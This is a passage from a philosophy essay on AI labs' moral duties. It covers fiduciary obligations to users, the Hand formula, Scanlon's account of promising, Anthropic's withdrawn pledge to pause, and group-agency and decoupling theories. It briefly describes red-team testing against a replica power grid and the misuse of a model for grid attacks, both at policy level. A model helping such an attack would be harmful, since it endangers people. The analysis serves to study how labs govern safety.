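Efficiency is an odd basis for her complaint, though. Most people would say that Birch wrongs her by endangering her life, whatever happens to the market. Pareto efficiency also ignores how gains and losses are shared, so an outcome can be efficient and still leave her in great danger. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also asks why a company would give up lawful profit to keep markets efficient. *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, a critique of Heath, adds that his theory can't be only about managers'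 professional duties, because well-behaved managers could not make a market efficient if other people in it went on exploiting its failures. Customers, investors and suppliers would need duties too, which brings Heath closer to a general ethics for everyone in a market.

### What a lab owes its users

The fullest recent account of AI developers' duties, Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), covers a different group, the people who use AI assistants over long periods. Lange argues that developers can become fiduciaries for these users. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretion over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange points out that developers control an assistant's behaviour and memory, while users can't see how it was trained and may come to rely on it heavily.

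Control and reliance are not enough, since employers also have power over their employees without being fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest. Lange thinks it can do this through design, by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned and so invites people to rely on it. Four duties follow:

- **Loyalty:** the developer must not put its own interests, such as keeping people engaged, above the user's.
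- **Care:** it must make informed decisions, which includes looking for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice.
- **Good faith:** it must change the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship.
- **Candour:** it must tell users about important features and changes.

These duties are stricter than a duty not to cause harm. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds. Similarly, Lange thinks a developer breaches its duty of loyalty when its interest in engagement shapes an assistant at the user's expense, even if no user comes to harm. The developer must remove the conflict of interest if it can, and otherwise keep it from affecting decisions, for example by separating the team that pursues engagement from the team that designs the assistant's behaviour. If it can do neither, it must stop the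 conflicted activity.

Fiduciary duties are special duties because they arise from a relationship. They resemble what Simmons calls obligations, which a particular party takes on by a voluntary act and owes to particular people. Lange says fiduciary duties go beyond harm-avoidance and other general moral considerations, but takes no position on whether they extend past the relationship between developer and user. Birch owes the ventilator patient loyalty and candour if she has relied on its assistant for months, but only what it owes any stranger if she has never used the assistant.

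The grid attacker, however, may be a loyal customer. Lange leaves room for general duties here, because good faith allows a developer to change an assistant to prevent abuse or protect third parties. But only a general duty explains why Birch must make that change for the patient's sake.

### How much risk, whose job and what evidence

The main objection to the general-ethics view is that the duty is too vague for a lab to act on. Everyone at Birch can agree not to expose strangers to unreasonable risk and still disagree about the release.

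Their first problem is how much risk is unreasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the size of the loss. For Birch, waiting costs $60 million. If a blackout would do $20 billion of damage, including a figure for lives lost, releasing early is careless when it adds more than a 0.3% chance of a blackout. The expected damage of $200 million in the earlier example assumed a 1% chance. If the true chance is 0.1%, the expected damage is only $20 million, and on this formula Birch may release. Two competent forecasters could easily differ by that much.

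The formula is also open to dispute because it adds up everyone's gains and losses, whereas Applbaum wants a reason the patient herself could reasonably accept. She might refuse even a tiny chance of death if the only benefit is cheaper software for somebody else. Yet if every stranger could veto every risk, nobody could run a power grid either. General ethics rules out extreme answers but leaves many others open.

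It is also unclear who must act. If everyone owes the duty, then the engineer who found the flaw, the manager who set the release date and the directors who approved the budget all owe it. Each may reasonably assume that another is dealing with the flaw. Each can also say that the risk isn't their responsibility, because none of them would be releasing the model alone.

They may disagree about evidence too. If ten testers fail to attack a simulated grid with the model's help, the model may be safe, or the testers may have been unskilled or short of time. General ethics doesn't determine how many attempts are enough, or whether Birch should wait for evidence of safety or go ahead until someone finds evidence of danger.

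This objection is serious because an engineer can't follow a duty to be reasonable the way she can follow a rule to run a particular test, and it is hard to blame her for breaching that duty. If the lab's own rules settle all the practical questions, those rules may seem to create the duty, with general ethics only supporting it.

### From a general duty to a named test

Defenders can reply that institutions specify what general duties require but don't create those duties. For example, no moral principle determines which side of the road to drive on, but once a country has chosen the left, driving on the right endangers people. The reason to keep left is then a duty of care that drivers already had before the country chose a side.

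*Special Ties and Natural Duties* quotes a related claim by John Rawls, that if a society's basic structure is reasonably just, everyone has a natural duty to do their part in it, whether or not they volunteered. This principle doesn't directly apply to a lab's internal rules, which are hardly part of society's basic structure. But it shows how someone can have a general duty to follow an institution's particular rules.

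Birch could get from the general duty to a particular test in five steps:

1. **Start with the duty.** Birch must not expose strangers to unreasonable risk.
2. **Name the harm.** Someone could use the model to shut down a regional power grid, and people who depend on electricity could die.
3. **Set a limit.** Birch adopts the 0.3% figure as the highest chance of a blackout it may add by releasing before the three months are up. It expects at most one serious attempt in that time, so an attempt must have less than a 0.3% chance of success.
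4. **Choose the evidence.** Birch builds a replica of a grid's control network and has automated attackers use the model against it, with its current safeguards switched on. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. Birch therefore requires 1,000 failures in a row.
5. **Give someone the job.** The head of testing must certify the result, and nobody else at Birch can approve the release without her signature.

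Birch now has a rule its staff can follow, which forbids early release until the head of testing certifies that all 1,000 attempts failed. Every step after the first involves judgement. If Birch expected ten serious attempts instead of one, it would need roughly 10,000 failed attempts in testing. If the replica were unrealistic, even a million failed attempts would be weak evidence.

Birch profits when these judgements are lenient, so it shouldn't be the only one making them. Lange's duty of care has the same problem, since it requires only reasonable monitoring. He thinks the threshold for what is reasonable is "better handled procedurally". A developer that calls some monitoring too expensive should submit that claim to reviewers who have no commercial tie to it, can see its data and cost estimates, and have the authority to publish their findings. Birch could ask similar reviewers to check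 its 0.3% limit and its replica grid.

Suppose management deletes the rule the night before release. On the general-ethics view, Birch still owes the patient protection, so it must run the test or find another that protects her at least as well. If the duty came from the rule instead, Birch would be free to go ahead. Passing the test doesn't end the duty either. If an engineer discovers a new method of attack the next morning, Birch can't defend itself by pointing to the certificate.

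The general duty leaves Birch some choice. Another lab might reasonably use a different replica or require 1,200 failures. If 1,000 failures gave the patient adequate protection, she could not complain that Birch had stopped there unless it had publicly promised 1,200.

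## The view that safety duties come from the lab's public commitments

On the commitment view, a lab that publishes a safety rule invites others to rely on it, so it owes them the act it described, even if neither its mission nor general ethics required exactly that act. If Birch had publicly promised 1,200 failed attacks in a row, it would be wrong to stop at 1,000, even if 1,000 protected the patient well enough.

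The view explains well who can complain, and about what. An engineer may have turned down a better-paid job because Birch's test was stricter than its rival's. A hospital may have chosen Birch's assistant for the same reason, and a legislator may have dropped a bill to make testing compulsory. They relied on what Birch told them, and Birch gained from it.

Labs benefit from being known for their safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies take an interest in the practice too. A company that uses its safety practices to attract recruits has little standing to tell them later that they were naive to believe in those practices.

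### Scanlon's principle of fidelity

Philosophers agree that breaking a promise is usually wrong but disagree about why. John Rawls argued that promising is a useful social practice and that people who break promises take unfair advantage of it. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people can bind themselves without any such practice. Liberman (2020) retells Scanlon's example of two strangers from different societies who stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's hunting weapon on their side, and manage to promise each other an exchange. If Scanlon is right, Anthropic could bind itself with the first safety framework in 2023, before the industry had any custom of keeping to such frameworks.

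Scanlon thought the duty came from the assurance that a promise gives. His principle of fidelity, which he called Principle F, has six conditions. They can be put in terms of a lab and an engineer who is deciding whether to join it:

1. The lab voluntarily and intentionally leads her to expect that it will pause if its safeguards aren't ready, unless she agrees to let it off.
2. The lab knows that she wants this assurance.
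3. The lab acts in order to give it to her, and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
4. She knows that the lab has these beliefs and intentions.
5. The lab means her to know this, and knows that she does.
6. She knows that the lab has this further knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold, the lab must pause unless she consents to its continuing or it has a special justification. The last three require the assurance to be given openly, so they exclude an engineer who has only seen a leaked memo. A published framework easily meets them for anyone who reads it.

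It is harder to show that a lab publishes its framework to assure anyone. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it had hoped the original would make its own staff treat safeguards as requirements, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies and inform future laws. A company can set an example without assuring anyone that it will keep to it, but this example would have had little influence if rivals and governments had expected Anthropic to drop the policy once it became burdensome. Anthropic therefore had a reason to want their confidence.

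Governments certainly wanted the assurance, since they asked for it at Seoul, and so did the outside critics who asked Anthropic's employees for it in person. The ventilator patient would presumably want it too, but she has never heard of any framework, so the lab has not led her to expect anything. Under Principle F, she only benefits from a promise made to other people, as a child does when a babysitter promises his parents not to leave the house.

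None of the six conditions requires the engineer to have relied on the assurance, for instance by taking the job. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) discusses the case Scanlon used to defend this, in which a man with an embarrassing secret asks someone who knows it to promise not to tell. The other person has to keep quiet even though the man would have done nothing differently without the promise. A lab therefore can't excuse itself by showing that nobody changed their plans because of its framework, although breaking its word does more harm if someone did.

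Under Principle F, the power to release a lab from an assurance belongs to whoever received it. The engineer could release the lab from its assurance to her, but not from its assurances to her colleagues, and nobody could release it on behalf of every reader of the framework. A promise to the public would then be almost impossible to escape, even if nearly everyone wanted it changed. Joint pledges partly avoid this problem because the governments that received the assurance are identifiable and could agree to new terms.

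Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argue that Scanlon's account is circular. The engineer feels assured because she thinks the lab will have a duty to keep its word, but on his account the lab has that duty only because she feels assured. Encarnacion (2024) defends Scanlon against this charge in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, but objects that the account would leave some people unable to make binding promises when they clearly can.

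That result is strange because it means a lab would owe less as its reputation got worse. A comment on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, as writing that he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's policy. If nobody had believed in it, Anthropic would have owed nothing under Principle F.

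### A promise or a statement of policy

A lab will often defend itself by saying that it announced a policy and never promised anything. The difference matters because giving notice is enough to change a policy but not to get out of a promise. A pharmacy that posts its closing time as nine o'clock can start closing at six next month if it changes the sign in good time. But if the pharmacist tells a customer that he will stay open until nine tonight so that she can collect her insulin, he has to stay open, even if he rings her at six to say he has changed his mind.

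The sign creates duties too. Scanlon has separate principles for expectations that people create without promising. People who create such expectations must not carelessly mislead others, and they must take reasonable steps to protect anyone who would lose by relying on those expectations. A timely warning can satisfy these principles, according to the notes from Pomona College, whereas Principle F requires the promised act itself. A lab therefore owes people a warning before it changes course if its safety framework is a policy, but it owes them the pause if the framework is a promise.

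Safety frameworks have features of both plans and promises. Anthropic called its document a policy, numbered the versions and describes it as a "living document". But in October 2024 it published descriptions of its planned safeguards that it labelled "non-binding", alongside requirements that it didn't label that way. In February 2026 it distinguished its new safety goals from hard commitments. Neither distinction would make sense if Anthropic had regarded all its rules as plans. However, a rule can bind a company's staff while it is in force without being a promise to outsiders, just as a speed limit binds drivers even though the council may raise it next year.

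### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause is the main test of the commitment view, because the company made it in fairly clear terms and later withdrew it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

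Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so it had pledged to pause until it met standards it had not yet written. Outside researchers still took the pledge seriously. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the pledge as a commitment to pause development.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic now distinguishes between the measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do and a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It also sets goals for itself in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

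Anthropic blamed a combination of three problems:

- **Ambiguous thresholds:** its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
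- **Slow governments:** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt official action, but politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach:** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by writing easy standards for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

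Anthropic's version history (2026) lists three more versions up to 26 May 2026, and none of them restored the pledge. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This gives outsiders no assurance, because Anthropic would have had that freedom without any policy. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. METR's count of nine versions is one higher than Anthropic's, so there may be a later version.

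### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making commitments it couldn't later abandon. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

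A commenter replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled talking with many Anthropic employees about his belief that the company had broken an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. He wrote that they had told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy did bind the company, and that in almost every conversation they said he should hold Anthropic to it.

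If he is right, those conversations fit Principle F closely. He wanted an assurance, the employees knew this and gave him one, and both sides understood what they were doing. It is still unclear whether the employees could speak for Anthropic. A shop assistant who promises a refund can bind the shop if customers have good reason to think she has the authority. Karnofsky's concession suggests that people had some reason to believe what Anthropic's employees told them.

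Anthropic's reasons don't show that it had become unable to keep its pledge, which it could do by either having the safeguards ready or pausing. If no company can build those safeguards alone, a company that made this pledge must pause, which is expensive but possible. The ambiguous thresholds don't remove the duty either, since Anthropic reports that it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution whenever it was unsure.

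A better defence would be that if Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, the public would face similar dangers from those companies' models, and Anthropic would lose its influence over the industry. That could be a special justification under Principle F. But people ask for promises partly to protect themselves in case the other side later decides that breaking its word would be best for everyone. An engineer who joined because of the pledge could reasonably expect Anthropic to listen to her before deciding that she was better off without the pledge.

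The critics also object to a pattern of changes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, and that it had already changed some requirements when they were inconvenient. A change made in May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, fits his complaint. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The footnote had previously excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

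In 2026, Anthropic could at least say that it changed the pledge before the higher standards applied. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A lab may revise its commitments, but people who rely on them would have good reason to object if it did so as the risk they cover was getting closer.

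In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of complaints about Anthropic, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological content. Those choices are evidence of good faith, but they can't fulfill Anthropic's duty to anyone it had promised something else.

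Anthropic probably broke a promise to the people its staff personally assured. People who knew only the document had a weaker assurance, because the document included a warning about rivals. Whether rivals had failed to match Anthropic is debatable. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind have broadly similar frameworks, but several of the frameworks METR compared have no conditions for halting development.

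### What a lab owes when it amends its framework

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. A lab that may rewrite its framework at any time and for any reason seems to be in this position, since it could delete an inconvenient rule and still comply with the framework.

Labs need some right to amend their commitments, because early rules can prove wrong. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic said the extra time had improved the tests, so it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The policy also set a sixfold safety margin, or "scaling buffer", which Anthropic's testers couldn't predict with confidence. Wildeford adds in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for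 AI safety* that voluntary rules let companies find out what works before governments turn it into law, as happened with aviation safety standards.

But a company can use the same freedom to escape a good rule. Wildeford points out that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they like and face few immediate consequences, and gives Google's abandoned weapons pledge as an example. Revocable rules also do little to slow a race. A lab may be willing to wait if it is confident that its rivals will wait too, but it can't be confident of that if they can cancel their rules as soon as waiting hurts them.

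A lab that amends its framework owes people at least notice of the change and the reasons for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic does fairly well by this standard. It publishes marked-up copies of its smaller revisions, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) page keeps the original wording of goals it has completed or meaningfully modified.

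Notice of a change is much less useful if a lab gives it only when the change takes effect. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day that version took effect, and its announcement mentions no earlier chance for outsiders to comment. Anthropic clarified two passages in version 3.1 in response to readers' questions, but the pledge had already been removed.

A fairer procedure would treat stricter and looser amendments differently. A lab could tighten a rule at once, since this wouldn't let down anyone who relied on its caution. It could loosen a rule only after a notice period, during which the old rule would stay in force while staff, governments and other labs raised objections. The lab in the opening case needs three months to finish its safeguards, so with a 90-day notice period they would be nearly ready by the time it could drop the rule. With a notice period of a week,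 it could still release early.

The lab would need an exception for emergencies. If hospitals were under attack and only the new model could protect them, the lab would have a special justification for releasing it to them immediately. The lab would still owe an explanation to everyone who had relied on the rule.

This procedure demands less than Principle F, because the people the lab hears from have no veto. That seems reasonable for a commitment to thousands of readers, none of whom can release the lab from it on behalf of the rest. A lab that wants more freedom can say so when it announces the rule.

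Anthropic made a public commitment in November 2026, when Amodei announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He also quotes Amodei as adopting the waiting period "as an experiment", so Anthropic could end it after fair warning without breaking a promise.

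Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January 2027 to improve its security and the model's behaviour. It plans to wait longer if that work falls short, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This is close to what the 2023 pledge would have required. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's share prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. Without a promise to remain this cautious, Anthropic could change course again just as quickly.

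In the same essay, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this a promise but finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that safe development was impossible. Anthropic could keep this promise only if it could reach that conclusion against its own commercial interests, and if someone there had the authority to act on it.

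## The view that an organisation's morality lies in its structure

Whether Anthropic could keep Amodei's promise to stop depends on how the company makes decisions. On the structure view, how an organisation makes decisions determines both its obligations and whether it meets them. Someone who wants to know whether Alder will hold back its model should ask who votes on releases and who must sign them off, and worry less about the wording of its mission.

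Philosophers and sociologists developed this view separately. Philosophers ask whether an organisation can have duties beyond those of the people in it, while sociologists ask why organisations adopt good rules and then ignore them.

### Whether a lab can have duties at all

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers hold that only individual people can be morally responsible, while others think a group such as a corporation can be responsible independently of its members. The two sides also disagree about whether facts about individuals could, in principle, explain everything a group does.

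The American philosopher Peter French made the best-known case for this view of corporations in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He reasoned that people hold someone accountable for an event only if that person brought it about intentionally, so a corporation can be accountable only if it can act intentionally. French thought it could, because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart showing who decides what and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own. In his example, three Gulf Oil executives read reports from their staff and vote on whether to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for voting yes, but if the vote follows company procedure and fits company policy, French describes it as Gulf Oil's decision, made for Gulf Oil's reasons. By the same reasoning, a lab can decide to delay a release even if one member of its release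 panel voted for the delay because he dislikes the product manager.

Manuel Velasquez replied in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983) that responsibility belongs to whoever forms an intention and carries it out with their own body. A company has no body, and the employees who act for it have their own intentions, so any blame belongs to them. John Danley objected, more practically, that decision charts don't show how companies actually make decisions. A lab's chart may give the release decision to a panel that in practice approves whatever date the chief executive has already announced. French would then credit the lab with reasons that played no part in the release.

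### A panel that accepts the reasons to hold and votes to release

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers List and Pettit gave a better reason to treat some groups as agents. They showed that a group may be unable to form a coherent view if it adopts the majority opinion on each question.

Suppose a lab has a three-person release panel. It must hold a model if and only if the model has crossed a capability threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. The members answer as follows:

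| | Threshold crossed? | Safeguards inadequate? | Hold the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three has reasoned badly. B would release the model because she trusts the safeguards, and C because he thinks the model isn't dangerous enough to need them. Yet a majority accepts each condition for holding the model, and a majority votes to release it. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while only one finds both and so holds the defendant liable.

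Suppose Alder and Birch both have panels with exactly these opinions. Alder's panel votes on the two conditions and lets the answers decide, so Alder holds its model. Birch's panel votes only on the final question, so Birch releases. The two labs would take opposite positions on the release, although their panels hold the same opinions. With a third condition, Alder's procedure can even override a unanimous panel. Suppose the panel must also find that the lab can withstand a delay, and each member rejects a different condition. All three members would then want to release the model, but each condition would still pass by two votes to one, so Alder would hold it.

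List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid the problem if it must work whatever consistent opinions each member holds, count every member equally, and decide every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. No such rule can guarantee that the group answers every question, avoids contradicting itself and accepts what follows from its answers.

The release panel shows why. "The threshold is crossed", "the safeguards are inadequate" and "these are not both true" each have two supporters, so a rule that counts members equally and treats questions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. The panel contradicts itself if it accepts them, and if it rejects them it has to say that neither condition holds and that both do.

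A lab therefore has to give something up, and List and Pettit discuss several ways to do it:

- Members can talk until their opinions line up from most to least worried. If C came to doubt both conditions, B would be the middle member, and the majority would agree with her on every question. The paradox arises when people are relaxed about a release for different reasons.
- The lab can give one person the last word, as companies often do with their directors or chief executive. This makes the lab's position coherent but may waste what everyone else knows.
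- The panel can give some questions priority, as Alder does by voting on the conditions. Members must first agree on which questions come first, and they may not. C might be so sure that the model is safe to release that he treats this as a reason to doubt the test results.
- The panel can require a large majority. With three questions, more than two-thirds of the members must support a statement before the panel accepts it.

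The last rule prevents contradictions. A panel of nine accepts a condition only if at least seven members do. If it accepts both conditions, at most two members reject each one, so "These are not both true" can get at most four votes, fewer than the seven it needs. But in the panel of three, a majority above two-thirds means all three members, and they don't all agree on any of the questions. The panel would reach no judgement, and the outcome would depend on the lab's default. The lab would release the model if releases proceed unless the panel objects, and hold it back if they need the panel's approval.

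The same problem can arise over months. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. A lab might announce in March that its model has crossed a threshold and in June that its safeguards fall short. If a majority wants to release the model in September, the lab has to withhold it anyway, withdraw one of its findings or break its own rule.

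### Who answers for the vote

Suppose Birch releases the model, an attacker uses it against the grid, and the ventilator patient dies. A was right about everything. B and C each made one honest mistake, B about the safeguards and C about the threshold, and neither thought that a dangerous model was going out unprotected. If only individuals can be responsible, perhaps nobody deserves blame in proportion to the harm. Defenders of group agency can say that Birch deserves that blame, because most of its panel had correctly accepted each reason to hold the model and its voting rule took no account of this. The people who chose the rule may share the blame if they could have foreseen the problem.

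Moen (2021) objects in *Eliminating Group Agency* that this kind of argument overlooks how people behave on committees. As he explains, List and Pettit's later work treats a group as an agent if the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume it has its own beliefs and goals. Their case depends on members voting sincerely, and Moen argues that members who care about the outcome often won't.

If B votes honestly on Alder's panel, Alder holds back a model that she wants to release. If she expects A to say that the threshold is crossed and C to say that it isn't, she can secure the release by voting no on that question. Alder then releases the model, just as Birch did, but its official finding is now that the threshold was not crossed, which both A and B believe to be false. Moen concludes that the members' preferences control such decisions, so observers should explain the decisions through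 the members and stop treating the group as an agent. He adds that no collective procedure can guarantee honest voting. In *Against Corporate Responsibility*, Moen (2023) concludes that members who control a group's attitudes in this way are morally responsible for what it does.

Moen is right that B is to blame if she lied about the threshold, and "the lab decided" would be a poor excuse. But his argument is weaker when members vote sincerely, as they might if they can't predict one another's votes or if the test results would expose a lie. A lab can also give the threshold question to testers who would gain nothing from an early release.

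The voting rule matters even if only individuals have duties. At Alder, B has to put a false statement on record to get the model released, and an investigator can compare that statement with the test results. At Birch, she can vote for release without giving any reason. Alder's rule therefore makes it easier both to find the person at fault and to hold the lab to its own findings.

### Why organisations adopt rules they don't follow

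In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because other people expect a respectable organisation to have them. A company with a safety department looks responsible to investors, governments and recruits, and this legitimacy helps it survive whether or not the department makes anything safer. But formal rules can get in the way of daily work. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations deal with this by decoupling the two, keeping the policy on paper while the work goes on as before. Organisations protect this arrangement by avoiding close inspection, leaving goals ambiguous and assuming everyone acts in good faith.

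Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Birch's policy staff may write a careful framework without seeing the release schedule, and its product managers may set that schedule without reading the framework. Both groups could sincerely tell a journalist that Birch takes safety seriously.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, argues that organisations in the same field grow alike because governments and others they depend on put pressure on them, because managers copy successful rivals when they don't know what works, and because professionals share the same training and ideas. AI labs face all of these pressures. Governments at the Seoul AI summit asked companies for safety frameworks, nobody has a settled method for measuring dangerous capabilities, and researchers move between labs. Anthropic wanted rivals to adopt policies like its own, and such imitation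 isn't necessarily bad, but it can spread a practice to every lab before anyone has shown that the practice works.

Patricia Bromley and Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't follow its own rule. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. If Birch skipped some of its 1,000 simulated attacks, that would be policy–practice decoupling. It would be means–ends decoupling if Birch ran all 1,000 against a replica that lacked the real grid's weakest component, and an auditor who checked the test log would find no violation.

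Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows its rules without achieving their purpose, was becoming more common as outsiders demanded more measurement and auditing. Inspection makes rules harder to ignore, but it also encourages staff to focus on whatever inspectors count. So if a regulator makes labs follow their safety frameworks, labs that had ignored them might start to comply without becoming safer.

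### Legal influences and powerless offices

A lab can also follow its rules but apply them with a bias. The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed the idea of institutional corruption in *Ethics in Congress* (1995) to describe corruption that needs no bribe and no greedy official. A legislator needs campaign contributions to do the job and may lawfully accept them, but the way he helps his donors can undermine the legislature's procedures. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied the idea more widely. He defines an institution as corrupt, roughly, when a systematic influence, even a legal one, diverts it from its purpose or makes it less able to achieve it. He compared the effect to that of a magnet on a compass.

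At a lab, the magnet might be the testers' shares in the company, or an outside evaluator's hope of getting access to the next model. Either can lead testers to interpret a doubtful result generously, without anyone falsifying it. But Lessig's account measures deviation from a purpose, and, as with Selznick's and Miller's accounts, it is hard to say which purpose counts. If Birch exists only to sell cheap models, commercial pressure on its testers doesn't divert it from its purpose.

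Ethics washing is a simpler charge, because it depends only on what a company claims about itself. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, define it as signalling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. They leave out intentions because outsiders can observe only behaviour. A company that makes no ethical claims can't be guilty of ethics washing, however badly it behaves, so the charge would fit Alder better than Birch.

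Biddle and his co-authors concentrate on companies that advertise an ethics office, by which they mean any unit that works with other units to bring the company's work into line with ethical values. They argue that the office is more than a symbol only if it has power, which they define using a 1971 theory by the organisation researcher David Hickson and colleagues. An office has power if it handles uncertainties that matter to the rest of the organisation, is hard to replace, and is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other units and the organisation's main work would quickly suffer if the office stopped working.

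Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council fails this test. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 to advise on difficult questions under its AI Principles, then dissolved it nine days later after people inside and outside the company objected to its membership. Even if the council had survived, its members would have been unpaid outsiders who met four times a year and gave advice that Google's research teams could ignore.

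Biddle and colleagues suggest applying the test elsewhere by asking whether the ethics office may refuse to approve a project, whether it has ever done so, and whether other units consistently obey it. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics office has a duty to answer such questions in good faith. If it won't, outsiders have some reason to suspect ethics washing, although the company may still be serious.

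Centrality is an awkward requirement for a safety office, because part of its job is to slow the main work down. If Birch abolished its head of testing and her veto together, its models would probably come out faster. She would be indispensable only if somebody else insisted on having her there. Biddle and his co-authors anticipate this problem. They expect an ethics office to have power when customers, governments, or people the company can't do without would punish the company for ignoring ethics, and they admit that such pressure is hard to sustain.

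Power isn't enough to clear a company either. An effective office may be too small for the company it oversees, or colleagues may use it to cover up misconduct. It may also enforce its rules only when convenient, for example by letting a product skip review because a deadline is close. The lab in the opening case would be doing this if it usually waited for its safeguards but made an exception whenever a rival was about to launch.

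### What would count against these accounts

These theories can explain almost anything after the event. A proponent can attribute similar frameworks at two labs to copying and dismiss an unusual one as being for show. The theories are useful only if they make predictions that could turn out to be false.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Group agency | Panels with similar opinions but different voting rules make different decisions | Senior managers get the result they want under any rule |
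| Policy–practice decoupling | Labs keep the commitments that outsiders can check more often than those they can't | Internal records show equal compliance with both |
| Means–ends decoupling | Closer auditing improves compliance but doesn't make releases safer | Labs that comply more fully have fewer serious incidents with comparable models |
| Imitation | Labs adopt rules like their rivals' even when their models pose different risks | Labs fit their rules to their own risks and drop borrowed rules that don't work |
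| Institutional corruption | Staff read borderline results more leniently when a rival is about to launch | They read the same results the same way whatever rivals are doing |
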